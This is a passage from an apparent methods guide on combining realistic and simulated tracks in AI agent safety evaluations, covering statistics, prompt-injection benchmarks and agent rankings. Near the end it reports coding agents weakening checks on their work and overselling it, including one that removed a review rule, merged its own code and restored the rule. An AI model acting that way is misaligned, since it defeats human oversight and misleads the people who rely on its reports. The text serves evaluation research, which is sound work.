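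With ten runs per task in each environment, every task has a rate instead of a single result. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of rates would miss a constant error, since it would still be perfect if every simulated rate were exactly 20 points too low. Caban recommends the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, which a constant error would lower, and proposes a minimum of 0.70.

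Agreement between the tracks can also be uninformative, because an agent that does nothing is safe in both environments on every task. Caban cites a study of agent benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks, so even success rates can reward inaction. The evaluator should record whether the agent completed the task as well as whether it behaved safely.

### Comparing rankings

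A firm that only has to choose between models A and B may not need accurate rates if both environments rank the models in the same order. For example, a simulator that understates every model's unsafe rate by 15 points still ranks the models correctly.

With two models, agreement on the order is very weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings agree half the time. The chance of a perfect match by luck is one in six for three models, one in 24 for four and one in 120 for five. An evaluator therefore needs at least four models for even a perfect match to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

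Two tracks rarely rank many models in exactly the same order, so researchers usually report Kendall's τ (tau). If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both tracks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Five models make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.6 means the tracks agree on eight pairs and disagree on two.

τ is unstable when models have close scores, because a few chance failures can swap their ranks. Before comparing two tracks, the evaluator can split each track's tasks in half at random and rank the models on each half. If the two halves of the file-system track produce different rankings, a low τ between that track and the simulated one is weak evidence that realism affects the ranking.

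### Benchmarks with more than one environment

Few published studies make this kind of comparison. In their survey of agent safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues report that cross-benchmark validation is absent and that nobody has checked benchmark results against data on real incidents.

One benchmark in the survey, RAS-Eval, could supply such a comparison because it can execute its tools either in simulation or for real. This security benchmark has 80 basic test cases, expanded to 3,802 variants, and covers 75 tools and 11 categories of software weakness. Li and colleagues report that, on average, attacks on the agents succeeded 73.4% of the time and task completion dropped by 36.8%. Testing whether the two modes agree would require separate rates for each mode on the same cases, which these averages don't provide. Because each basic case has about 48 variants, the comparison should treat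 the 80 basic cases as the independent units.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made evaluations, includes a version of *AgentDojo*. The documentation for this version lists a set of office tasks called Workspace and an extended set called Workspace Plus, which adds a terminal in a container. Workspace Plus includes all 40 Workspace user tasks and two that need the terminal. An evaluator could also run the 40 shared tasks in both sets to see whether access to a terminal changes how often hidden instructions succeed. The e-mail and calendar would still be simulated, so this would measure the effect of one realistic tool.

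Li and colleagues ran models on both sets, excluding the tasks that need the container. Model rankings agreed well among AgentDojo's four other workspaces, with a τ between 0.76 and 0.92. For Workspace Plus, τ was only about 0.38, even though almost all its tasks come from one of those four. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because only five models completed it, and with so few, a τ of 0.38 could easily arise by chance.

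The Inspect Evals documentation also shows how much a score can change when realism does not. It gives results for two older models from AgentDojo's original leaderboard and from the Inspect version, which uses its own software to run the agent and call the tools:

| Attacks that succeeded | Original leaderboard | Inspect version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 31.4% |

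The models rank in the same order, but GPT-4o's rate differs by 16 points. Some of that gap may come from the choice of tasks, since only the leaderboard figures explicitly exclude Workspace Plus. An evaluator who builds the realistic and simulated tracks with different agent software could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of realism.

### Simulated users and real people

Researchers have compared simulated *users* with people more directly. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent helps a user with tasks such as changing a retail order, and a language model usually plays the user. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks.

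The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. This variation does not directly measure how far any simulator is from a human user, but when two simulators produce success rates 9 points apart, at most one can match the rate with human users. An evaluator who uses only one simulator cannot detect this problem. Running the simulated half of each matched pair with two different simulators would reveal it with modest extra effort.

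The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on challenging tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Averaging across tasks partly cancels these errors, so an evaluator should compare the tracks separately at each difficulty level.

The study also found that simulated users asked more questions, were more polite and took turns less naturally than people. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, agents succeeded less often and the simulated results were less accurate than for speakers of Standard American English. The pattern was similar for Indian English speakers. Simulated results can therefore match those from one group of users well and those from another poorly, so a firm should recruit testers who resemble its own staff.

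Caban also concludes that a high rate of agreement between judges is no substitute for matched pairs. Agreement on how to score a simulated conversation shows only that the judges interpret the transcript in the same way, and the transcript may be unlike anything a customer would say.

These results concern task success in conversations and may not carry over to unsafe actions on files. Making a simulated customer too polite is quite a different error from failing to record that a file in a simulated folder was deleted.

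Accuracy at each step also doesn't guarantee agreement over a whole session. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators that describe an environment in text, cites a study in which language models trained to predict the next state were about 99% accurate in structured text games such as ALFWorld. At that rate, if errors were independent, a session of 40 actions would have only a 67% chance of containing none. Many such errors would not affect what the agent does, though. Matched pairs measure the agent's behaviour directly, so there is no need to guess which errors matter.

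### Do realistic environments produce higher unsafe rates?

Li and colleagues claim that they do. According to the survey, benchmarks with greater environment fidelity consistently report higher unsafe rates than less realistic ones that test similar risks. If this were reliable, an evaluator could at least assume that a simulated rate is too low. The survey's main evidence is a comparison of two benchmarks:

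| | OpenAgentSafety | ToolEmu |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Real tools in containers | Tools emulated by GPT-4 |
| Unsafe rate given | 50% to 86% | 23.9% |
| What the rate covers | Tasks classed as safety-vulnerable, with harmless prompts | The safest agent tested |
| Size | 356 tasks with several turns | 144 test cases |
| Scoring | Rules and a language-model judge | Language-model judge |

The comparison is between a range of rates from OpenAgentSafety and the lowest rate of any agent in ToolEmu. The other ToolEmu agents failed more often, so using their rates would narrow the gap. The denominators also differ. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are safety-vulnerable and an agent acts unsafely in 30 of those 40. Its unsafe rate is 75% of the vulnerable tasks but 30% of all tasks. The models, tasks and scoring also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fidelity.

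Agent-SafetyBench, which is also in the survey, is a counterexample. It covers some of the same risks in 349 sandboxed environments, at a lower level of fidelity than OpenAgentSafety. Its 16 agents averaged a safety score of 30.4%, which implies unsafe behaviour in roughly 70% of cases, well within OpenAgentSafety's range. ToolEmu is also the only one of the 40 benchmarks at its level of fidelity, so nobody can tell from this collection whether its low rate is due to emulation or to its particular test cases.

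Li and colleagues explain the claimed pattern with "security by incompetence", in which an agent looks safe only because it lacks the skill to do harm. The phrase comes from WASP, the survey's one benchmark on live systems, where agents often began to follow an attacker's instructions. But agents are more likely to get stuck on a complicated real website than in a short simulated scenario. Incompetence should therefore often lower the unsafe rate in realistic environments, which would work against the claimed pattern.

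Real tools can cause damage that a simulator leaves out, but they can also stop a clumsy agent before it causes any. Either effect could be larger in a particular evaluation. Li and colleagues recommend reporting safety at matched levels of ordinary task performance. For matched pairs, the evaluator can compare how often the agent completes harmless tasks in each environment. If A finishes 90% of them in simulation and 50% on real files, its unsafe rates are hard to compare.

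### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran up to twelve models on each of three benchmarks and used published results for the fourth:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Whether agents carry out openly harmful requests | 50 |
| InjecAgent | Whether agents obey instructions hidden in tool output | 50 |
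| AgentDojo | The same, across several workspaces | 250 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether agents break rules to meet a performance target | 78 to 80 |

They measured the overall agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks and sees how far these totals spread out:

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If all the rankings are identical, the totals spread as widely as possible and W is 1.

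For the 11 models with results on every benchmark, W was 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, so Li and colleagues found no evidence that the rankings agree. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can determine which model looks safest. But four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so a value of 0.10 means that the rankings tend, if anything, to run in opposite directions.

Even taken at face value, this result shows little about how realistic and simulated tracks compare, because the four benchmarks test different risks. A model may refuse to help with fraud and still obey an instruction hidden in an e-mail. AgentHarm and InjecAgent are sandboxed, and Debenedetti and colleagues describe AgentDojo's environments as simulated, so only ODCV-Bench has real tools. It is also the only one about performance targets.

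Two of the rankings also contain little information. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models scored zero and tied for first place. On AgentHarm, nine of the 11 had between two and eight unsafe results in 50 cases, so close that chance could change much of their order. With rankings this rough, W would probably be well below 1 even if the benchmarks measured the same thing.

### Which way AgentDojo's score runs

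The AgentDojo results raise a more basic problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score 1.00, which Li and colleagues take to mean that every attack on them succeeded. Grok 4.20 scores 0.40, which makes it the safest model on AgentDojo, but it is the least safe of the 11 ranked models on the other three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as "1 − security", which is correct only if "security" means the share of attacks that failed. In the AgentDojo paper, Debenedetti and colleagues describe the security function as checking whether the attacker's goal *has been met*. By that definition, "1 − security" is the share of attacks that failed, and 1.00 is the best possible score.

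The survey's tests included Workspace Plus, which belongs to the extended version of the benchmark, so that version's definition of security may apply. But the Inspect Evals documentation defines security ambiguously, first as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and then, in brackets, as the targeted attack success rate.

The scores suggest that the column is reversed. If it is read as printed, GPT-5.4 obeyed every hidden instruction on AgentDojo but none of 50 on InjecAgent, where Li and colleagues used the stronger of two kinds of attack. In the Inspect version, only 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than Claude Opus 4.6. However, Llama 4 Maverick obeyed 42% of the hidden instructions on InjecAgent, so its AgentDojo score of 0.92 makes more sense as printed, as a high rate of successful attacks, than reversed, as a low one.

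Li and colleagues argue that the scores of 1.00 reflect real vulnerability because the models' rankings are consistent across workspaces. The rankings would be equally consistent if the score were reversed, since it would be reversed in every workspace.

Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W from about 0.19 to 0.56, calculated from the rounded scores in the survey with the usual correction for ties. The first figure differs from the published 0.10, perhaps because of rounding or a different treatment of ties. Part of the increase comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Li and colleagues' strongest correlation between two benchmarks, a τ of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53.

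W = 0.10 is not good evidence that safety benchmarks disagree until someone checks the original logs to see whether a security value of 1 means the agent resisted the attack or carried it out. The value recorded for a run in which the agent plainly did what the attacker wanted would show this. Before calculating any correlation between two tracks, an evaluator should check the scoring direction of each track using one run known to be safe and one known to be unsafe.

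### Rates in real use

Two tracks can agree perfectly without either matching real use. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from their own internal work. They looked for two kinds of misbehaviour: monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

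The researchers called a case severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one case of monitor evasion, an agent removed the rule that a reviewer must approve changes, merged its own code into the main version of the project and then restored the rule.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the opposite side of every severe case and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers refined the criteria on 100 randomly chosen sessions and compared the results with a small set labelled by people.

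This procedure mainly guards against false alarms, so the true rates may be higher. The judges had difficulty with lies of omission, such as when an agent calls its code ready to merge without mentioning that it skipped a required review. The transcripts also didn't always show how much a skipped test mattered, or whether a user who carried on without complaint had accepted the shortcut.

An evaluator can't compare the 1.9% directly with a track's unsafe rate, because many of the sessions had no review step to evade. If a fifth of the sessions had one, the rate among those sessions would be 9.5%. A benchmark with a review step in every task could then have an unsafe rate of 10% and be consistent with real use.

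A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review. The rate could therefore be quite different among other users. The sessions also can't be used to rank models, because people chose different models for different kinds of work.

The researchers point out that ranking the models would require giving them all the same tasks. An evaluator with access to recorded sessions could rebuild some of them as file-system tasks, add a simulated version of each, and run every model several times in both. The sample would also need to include sessions in which nothing went wrong, because a set of only recorded failures would exaggerate the unsafe rate in both environments.

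## When and how tracks can be combined

A single score for each of models A and B is useful if it estimates a specific quantity, such as the share of jobs on a small firm's shared drive in which the agent does damage. The pooled scores of 6.0% and 8.0% don't estimate any such quantity. Other ways of combining the tracks can produce more useful scores, but each relies on assumptions that the evaluator has to check first.

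### Conditions for a single number

Two tracks can be combined only if they measure the same property. If the file-system track counts deleted files and the simulated track counts leaked documents, a combined rate describes neither problem. To check that the tracks match, the evaluator can write a one-sentence definition of an unsafe run and see whether it fits every task in both tracks.

Benchmarks can share a task format without measuring the same property. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to Terminal-Bench's task format so that any agent can attempt any of them. They ran eight models on 54 of these benchmarks, including StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and CodePDE, which tests whether they can write code to solve differential equations. An average of a model's scores on those two benchmarks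 would have no clear meaning.

The tracks also need the same scoring rule. If a disk check scores one track and a judge reading transcripts scores the other, the average mixes two definitions of "unsafe", and a change in the judge's instructions could change the ranking.

Finally, the evaluator must name a target setting and derive the weights from it. Suppose the firm reviews 500 requests its staff made last quarter and finds that 350 resemble the file-system tasks and 150 resemble the simulated scenarios, which are mostly about e-mail and calendars. The weights are then 0.7 and 0.3, which gives A an unsafe rate of 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5% and B a rate of 9.4%. Survey statisticians call this kind of weighting post-stratification.

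These weights correct the mix of tasks but not the simulator's errors. The firm's staff will give the agent a real mailbox. If the simulation misses half of A's unsafe actions in mailbox jobs, the true rate of unsafe actions for those jobs is 10%, and the combined rate should be 24%. Changing the weights cannot reveal this error because it is in one of the track rates.

An evaluator who only wants to rank agents can tolerate more error. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) predicts agents' full results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. With the best task-selection method in each test, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.96, even for agents built on unfamiliar software. The predicted scores were much less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation in actual scores in the easiest test, but 65% when the agents used unfamiliar software and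 54% with a random split of the agents.

Those subsets came from the same benchmarks as the full results, and the scores measured success rather than safety. They are therefore weak evidence that rankings carry over from simulation to real files, and the ranking of A and B does not carry over.

### Macro-averages and the choice of weights

The macro-average reverses the pooled order. A's is (30% + 5%) / 2 = 17.5%, and B's is (10% + 7.9%) / 2 = 9.0%. Other weights give other results:

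| Weight of the file-system track | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (pooled score) | 6.0% | 8.0% | A |
| 12.7% | 8.2% | 8.2% | Tie |
| 50% (macro-average) | 17.5% | 9.0% | B |
| 70% (the firm's requests) | 22.5% | 9.4% | B |

A's unsafe rate is 20 points higher than B's on files and 2.9 points lower in simulation. If w is the weight on files, the pooled rates are equal when 20 × w = 2.9 × (1 − w), which gives w = 2.9 / 22.9, or about 12.7%. A looks worse than B at any higher weight and better at any lower one.

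The 12.7% is uncertain, because the 20-point gap comes from only 40 tasks per model. The gap's 95% interval runs from 3 points, where the models would tie at a weight of about 49%, to 37 points, where they would tie at about 7%. A firm whose work is 70% file tasks can ignore this uncertainty, but one whose work is 20% file tasks can't be confident which model is safer for it.

An equally weighted average depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks into tracks. Suppose the evaluator splits the simulated track into seven smaller tracks, such as e-mail, calendars and web forms, and each agent's unsafe rate is the same in all seven. The file-system track is now one of eight, with a weight of 12.5%. A's macro-average falls to 8.1% and B's to 8.2%, so A looks marginally safer again, although no agent has behaved differently.

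Equal weights suit a benchmark that makes a general claim about varied tasks. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* introduces HumanStudy-Bench, in which language models play the participants in 12 published experiments. Each statistical test receives a score for how well the simulated and human results agree. The benchmark averages the test scores within each hypothesis, then the hypothesis scores within each study, then the study scores. Every study counts equally, even though the human samples ranged from tens to thousands of people and the simulated samples match their sizes.

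Even this careful average obscures large differences between types of study. When instructed to play a human participant, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.43 overall, but 0.62 on the social psychology studies and 0.26 on those about strategic interaction.

A macro-average also gains little precision from a large simulated track. A's macro-average of 17.5% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the 40 file-system tasks account for 99% of its variance. The macro-averages of A and B differ by 8.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 17.

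Shi and colleagues used a more elaborate method to compare AI models across unlike benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks accounted for about three quarters of the variance in scores, so they fitted a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates how much each AI model raises or lowers scores relative to that baseline. The highest and lowest AI model effects differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the difference for the agent software used with the models.

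Giving each benchmark its own baseline avoids penalising models for attempting a hard one. The method works best if each AI model's advantage is similar across benchmarks, and Shi and colleagues found that the better models were usually better on many benchmarks. But for A and B, a single overall effect per model would average a 20-point disadvantage with a 2.9-point advantage, and the evaluator would again have to decide how much weight to give each.

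### Meta-analysis

Meta-analysis combines several studies of the same quantity. The simplest version, the fixed-effect model, assumes that all the studies have the same true value and differ only by chance. It weights each one by the inverse of its variance, which for a proportion is p(1 − p)/n:

| Track, model A | Unsafe rate | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-system tasks | 30% | 0.00525 | 0.9% |
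| Simulated scenarios | 5% | 0.00005 | 99.1% |

The combined rate is 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 6.6%. B's is 8.0%, so A looks safer.

This method gives the file-system track even less weight than pooling does. The simulated track gains weight both from its 960 runs and from its low unsafe rate, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero. The formula weights by precision and has no term for bias, so a simulator that misses most of A's failures gets extra weight for missing them.

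HumanStudy-Bench avoids these weights partly because its studies measure different effects, so they have no single true value to estimate. A's two tracks fail the same assumption, as a standard test shows. Cochran's Q measures how far results differ relative to their sampling error. With two tracks, it is the squared difference between the rates divided by the sum of their variances:

Q = 0.25² / (0.00525 + 0.00005) ≈ 11.8

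If both tracks had the same true rate, Q would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. I² estimates the share of observed variation due to real differences rather than chance. For two tracks, it equals (Q − 1)/Q, which is about 92% here.

Combining tracks only when Q is not significant would keep readers from comparing models A and B properly, because B, with a Q of 0.19, would have one reported rate and A would have two. B's low Q is also weak evidence that its tracks agree, because the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −7 to 12 points.

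Statisticians often respond to a high Q with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rates vary around an overall mean. The model estimates their spread and adds the corresponding variance to that of each track, which makes the weights more equal. The DerSimonian-Laird estimator, a common choice, gives a spread of 17 points for model A. The file-system track then gets 46% of the weight, and the combined rate is 16.5%, close to the macro-average.

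Two tracks provide only one difference, which is hardly enough to estimate that spread. Suppose the evaluator knew that A's true rates were exactly 30% and 5%, which have a standard deviation of 17.7 points. If track rates followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of all such tracks would run from about 8 points to more than 500, an upper limit far higher than percentages allow.

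The usual interval for the combined rate does not account for this uncertainty and runs from −8% to 41%. With two tracks, the Hartung–Knapp method accounts for it by multiplying the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the resulting interval for A covers every rate from 0% to 100%.

More tracks would make the random-effects mean easier to estimate, but it would still be an average over a population of possible tracks. The firm with the shared drive has no reason to want an average of A's rate on real files and its rate in a simulator.

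### Correcting the simulated rate with matched pairs

Matched pairs offer a way to use the simulated runs without averaging them with the real ones. The evaluator treats each simulated result as a prediction of what would happen on real files and uses the pairs to measure how wrong those predictions are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for scientists who have a few accurate measurements and many machine-learning predictions. Their formula for a mean is an older tool from survey statistics, the difference estimator:

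corrected rate = simulated rate on all scenarios + mean of (real − simulated) over the pairs

In the second term, an unsafe run counts as 1 and a safe run as 0. The result estimates the rate on real files, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a weight for each track.

Suppose the evaluator had drawn the 40 file-system tasks at random from the same population as the 960 scenarios, then run each one both on real files and in simulation. A acts unsafely in 12 of the real runs. In simulation, it acts unsafely on two of those 12 tasks and on none of the other 28. The mean difference is (12 − 2)/40, or 25 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated rate of 5% gives a corrected rate of 30%.

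The file-system tasks alone already gave 30%, so any benefit has to come from a narrower interval. Its half-width is:

1.96 × √(variance of (real − simulated)/40 + variance of simulated/960)

For A, the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.1875/40 + 0.0475/960), or 13.5 points, compared with 14.2 for the file-system tasks alone. The 960 simulated runs add about as much precision as four more real tasks would. Even unlimited simulated runs would only reduce the half-width to 13.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 differences between real and simulated results.

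A better simulator would make the method far more useful, and a bad one can make the estimate worse:

| Simulated versions of A's tasks | Half-width of interval | Real tasks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 14.2 points | 40 |
| Catch 2 of 12 failures, no false alarms | 13.5 points | 44 |
| Catch 10 of 12 failures, no false alarms | 7.3 points | 152 |
| 30% unsafe, unrelated to the real results | 20.3 points | 20 |

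The third row is only approximate because it is based on two missed failures. In the last row, the simulator's average is right, but its results don't predict which tasks fail, so subtracting them adds noise.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says that poor predictions merely fail to improve efficiency and do not make the conclusions invalid. The interval in the last row is valid, but an evaluator would have done better to ignore the simulation.

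### Reducing the influence of a poor simulator

*PPI++* (2023), an extension of the method, multiplies the simulated results by a number that shrinks towards zero as their correlation with the real results weakens. At zero, the estimate uses only the real runs. In the example where simulation catches 2 of 12 failures, the best multiplier is about 0.71, and the half-width falls slightly further, to 13.3 points. The paper's theory and experiments suggest that this version is essentially never worse than using the real results alone.

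*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for large samples but can fail for small ones, because the evaluator has to estimate the multiplier from the same few pairs. Errors in that estimate can reduce precision by more than the simulated runs improve it. For normally distributed data and a very large simulated set, the simulated runs improve precision only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. With 40 pairs, the threshold is about 0.16.

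A's real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.35, which is above that threshold. For yes-or-no results, though, the exact condition also depends on how common simulated failures are and how often they match real ones. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same pairs to choose the multiplier and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the pairs into two halves avoids this but makes the multiplier less accurate.

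Clearing the threshold means only that the simulated runs help at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers a stricter rule of thumb for small evaluations that use language models as judges. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worthwhile, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. If the same rule applies to simulators, A's squared correlation of 0.12 is too low. The simulator that catches 10 of 12 failures would reach 0.78.

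The evaluator can also estimate in advance how many pairs a study needs, using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper warns that treating predictions as real measurements leads to samples that are too small. With the simulator that catches one failure in six, estimating A's rate to within 10 points would take 74 real tasks instead of 81. But the evaluator would also have to build 74 simulated twins, so writing seven more file-system tasks would probably be easier.

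### The pairs have to be a random sample

The correction assumes that the simulator's average error is the same in the paired tasks as in the rest. In the basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, which implies this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to robots, gives a procedure that satisfies the assumption. The evaluator draws all the test environments at random, then picks a random subset for real trials and simulates the rest.

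The original evaluation of A and B does not meet this condition because its file-system tasks and simulated scenarios came from separate sources. Building twins for the 40 tasks later would not give an evaluator a random sample of the 960 scenarios.

The simulated results can reveal the problem. In the earlier example, A acted unsafely in 12.5% of the twins and 5% of the other scenarios, which suggests that the twins come from a riskier set of tasks. The formula would give 5% + (30% − 12.5%) = 22.5%. That figure is right for the population from which the 960 scenarios were drawn only if simulation also understates the rate by 17.5 points in that population, and nobody has run any of those scenarios on real files.

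An evaluator starting from scratch can avoid this with little extra work by writing 1,000 scenarios and choosing 40 at random to build in containers. Some of the 40 will be awkward to build, but replacing them with easier ones would bring the problem back.

### Results with robots

Robotics researchers face the same problem as the evaluator of A and B, because trials on hardware take much longer than simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on a robot arm that picks up objects. They bought about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. They then repeatedly drew 60 objects with paired real and simulated results and added as many as 700 simulated objects, or over 2,100 for the second control program.

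| Control program and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same robot, control program and simulator. The only difference is that one leaves out the hardest starting position. The simulator's results showed that this position was harder than the others, but they didn't predict the smaller differences among the rest. A high correlation in an agent evaluation could likewise arise if the simulator only distinguishes trivial tasks from very hard ones. The evaluator should therefore measure the correlation again whenever the mix of tasks changes.

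In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the method stopped improving within the first 5,000. Differences between real and simulated results limited how much the simulated trials could help.

Badithela and colleagues improved the match by using the same random seeds in both environments and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one. An agent evaluator could similarly run each simulated twin several times and use the average as the prediction. This would reduce noise from the agent's randomness but would not reveal a side effect that the simulator never produces.

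The robot study did not fully meet the sampling condition either. Its additional simulated objects came from a public collection because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists. The researchers removed objects unlike any in the real set and treated the 120 real objects as an approximation of the population they cared about.

### Correcting a judge instead of a simulator

Evaluators of language models more often use this correction for automated judges. A language model scores all the transcripts, people score a random sample of them, and evaluators use the differences on that sample to correct the model's average score. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulated experiments with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

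This can make the 5% simulated rate a more accurate measure of what A did in simulation. It doesn't bring the rate any closer to A's behaviour on real files, because the people and the judge read the same simulated transcripts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of other cases it passes). If there are no false alarms, the corrected rate is the flagged rate divided by the sensitivity. For A's simulator, this gives 5% / (2/12) = 30%, the same as before.

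The estimate is unstable when sensitivity is low, though, because dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies its error. The estimate would be 20% if the simulated versions had caught three of the 12 failures, and 60% if they had caught one. The matched-pair formula adds a correction instead of dividing, so its estimate would only change from 27.5% to 32.5%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. Their result concerns judges, so it doesn't directly limit simulators, which can be accurate about a file system without being as capable as the agent.

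### METR's common scale

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, combines tasks from different sources by placing them on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete each task, rather than by averaging success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three sources. The first supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people a few seconds, the second 97 tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and the third seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

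For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human working time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task.

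This makes the result less dependent on how many tasks each source contributes. Adding 1,000 tasks of a few seconds each would raise a capable model's pooled success rate almost to 100% but barely change its time horizon, because the curve already predicts success on such tasks. METR also limits the influence of groups of similar tasks. It weights each task by one over the square root of its group's size, so a group of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

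The method assumes that the time a task takes people captures most of what makes it hard, whatever the task's source. The original tasks can't fully test this, because all the shortest ones come from one source. If those tasks were also easier for models because they are artificial, that would look like an effect of their length in the curve.

In one of METR's checks on the effect of realism, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work, such as whether the environment changes during the task and whether mistakes are irreversible. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they had improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves. Even the messier half was tidy compared with much real work, so this is better evidence about the rate of improvement than about how well models would perform in an office.

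The researchers also tried SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found that the horizon doubled in under three months instead of about seven. They suggested that the difference comes partly from the time estimates for those problems, which assume an engineer who already knows the code.

In a small test on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An agent that can complete a job that takes a contractor three hours may therefore be doing what a regular employee finishes in about half an hour or less, so a firm reading the time horizon needs to know whose working time it is based on.

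METR expanded its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), but the tasks are mainly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most are scored automatically. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports a correction to the analysis that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the estimates depend partly on the details of the curve. As of May 2026, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which it would fail half the time.

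Models A and B would need a different scale, because the time a person takes to tidy a folder doesn't indicate how likely an agent is to delete the wrong file. An evaluator could rate each task on how well hidden the damage is and how strongly the request encourages shortcuts. Before combining the tracks using those ratings, the evaluator would need to test on matched pairs whether tasks with the same rating produce similar unsafe rates on real files and in simulation.

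## Reporting results by track, and reading reports that pool

An evaluator who keeps the tracks separate has to decide which result to report first, how much to say about each track, and what to offer readers who want a single figure. Readers have more reason to trust those decisions if the evaluator made them before seeing any results.

### Decisions before the first run

The evaluator first writes down the target setting and names a primary track, whose result will head the report. For the small firm with the shared drive, the primary track is the file-system track. The primary track doesn't have to be the most realistic one. If the firm wanted an agent only to answer e-mail, with no access to the drive, a simulated mailbox might be closer to the job than a real folder.

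Choosing the primary track after seeing the results allows bias, since model A's developer would prefer the simulated track and model B's developer would prefer the file-system track. It also makes false findings more likely even when nobody is biased. If two models behave identically and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level on each of two independent tracks, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Clinical researchers register a primary outcome before a trial for the same reason.

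The plan should also set the weights for any combined figure and the rule for excluding runs. An evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results can make either A or B the winner.

### What to state about each track

A description of a track should state the track's level of environment fidelity and what produces the tool replies. "Sandboxed" alone is too vague, because it covers most agent safety benchmarks. A more specific description, such as "A language model writes the tool replies from the session so far", lets a reader know which errors to expect.

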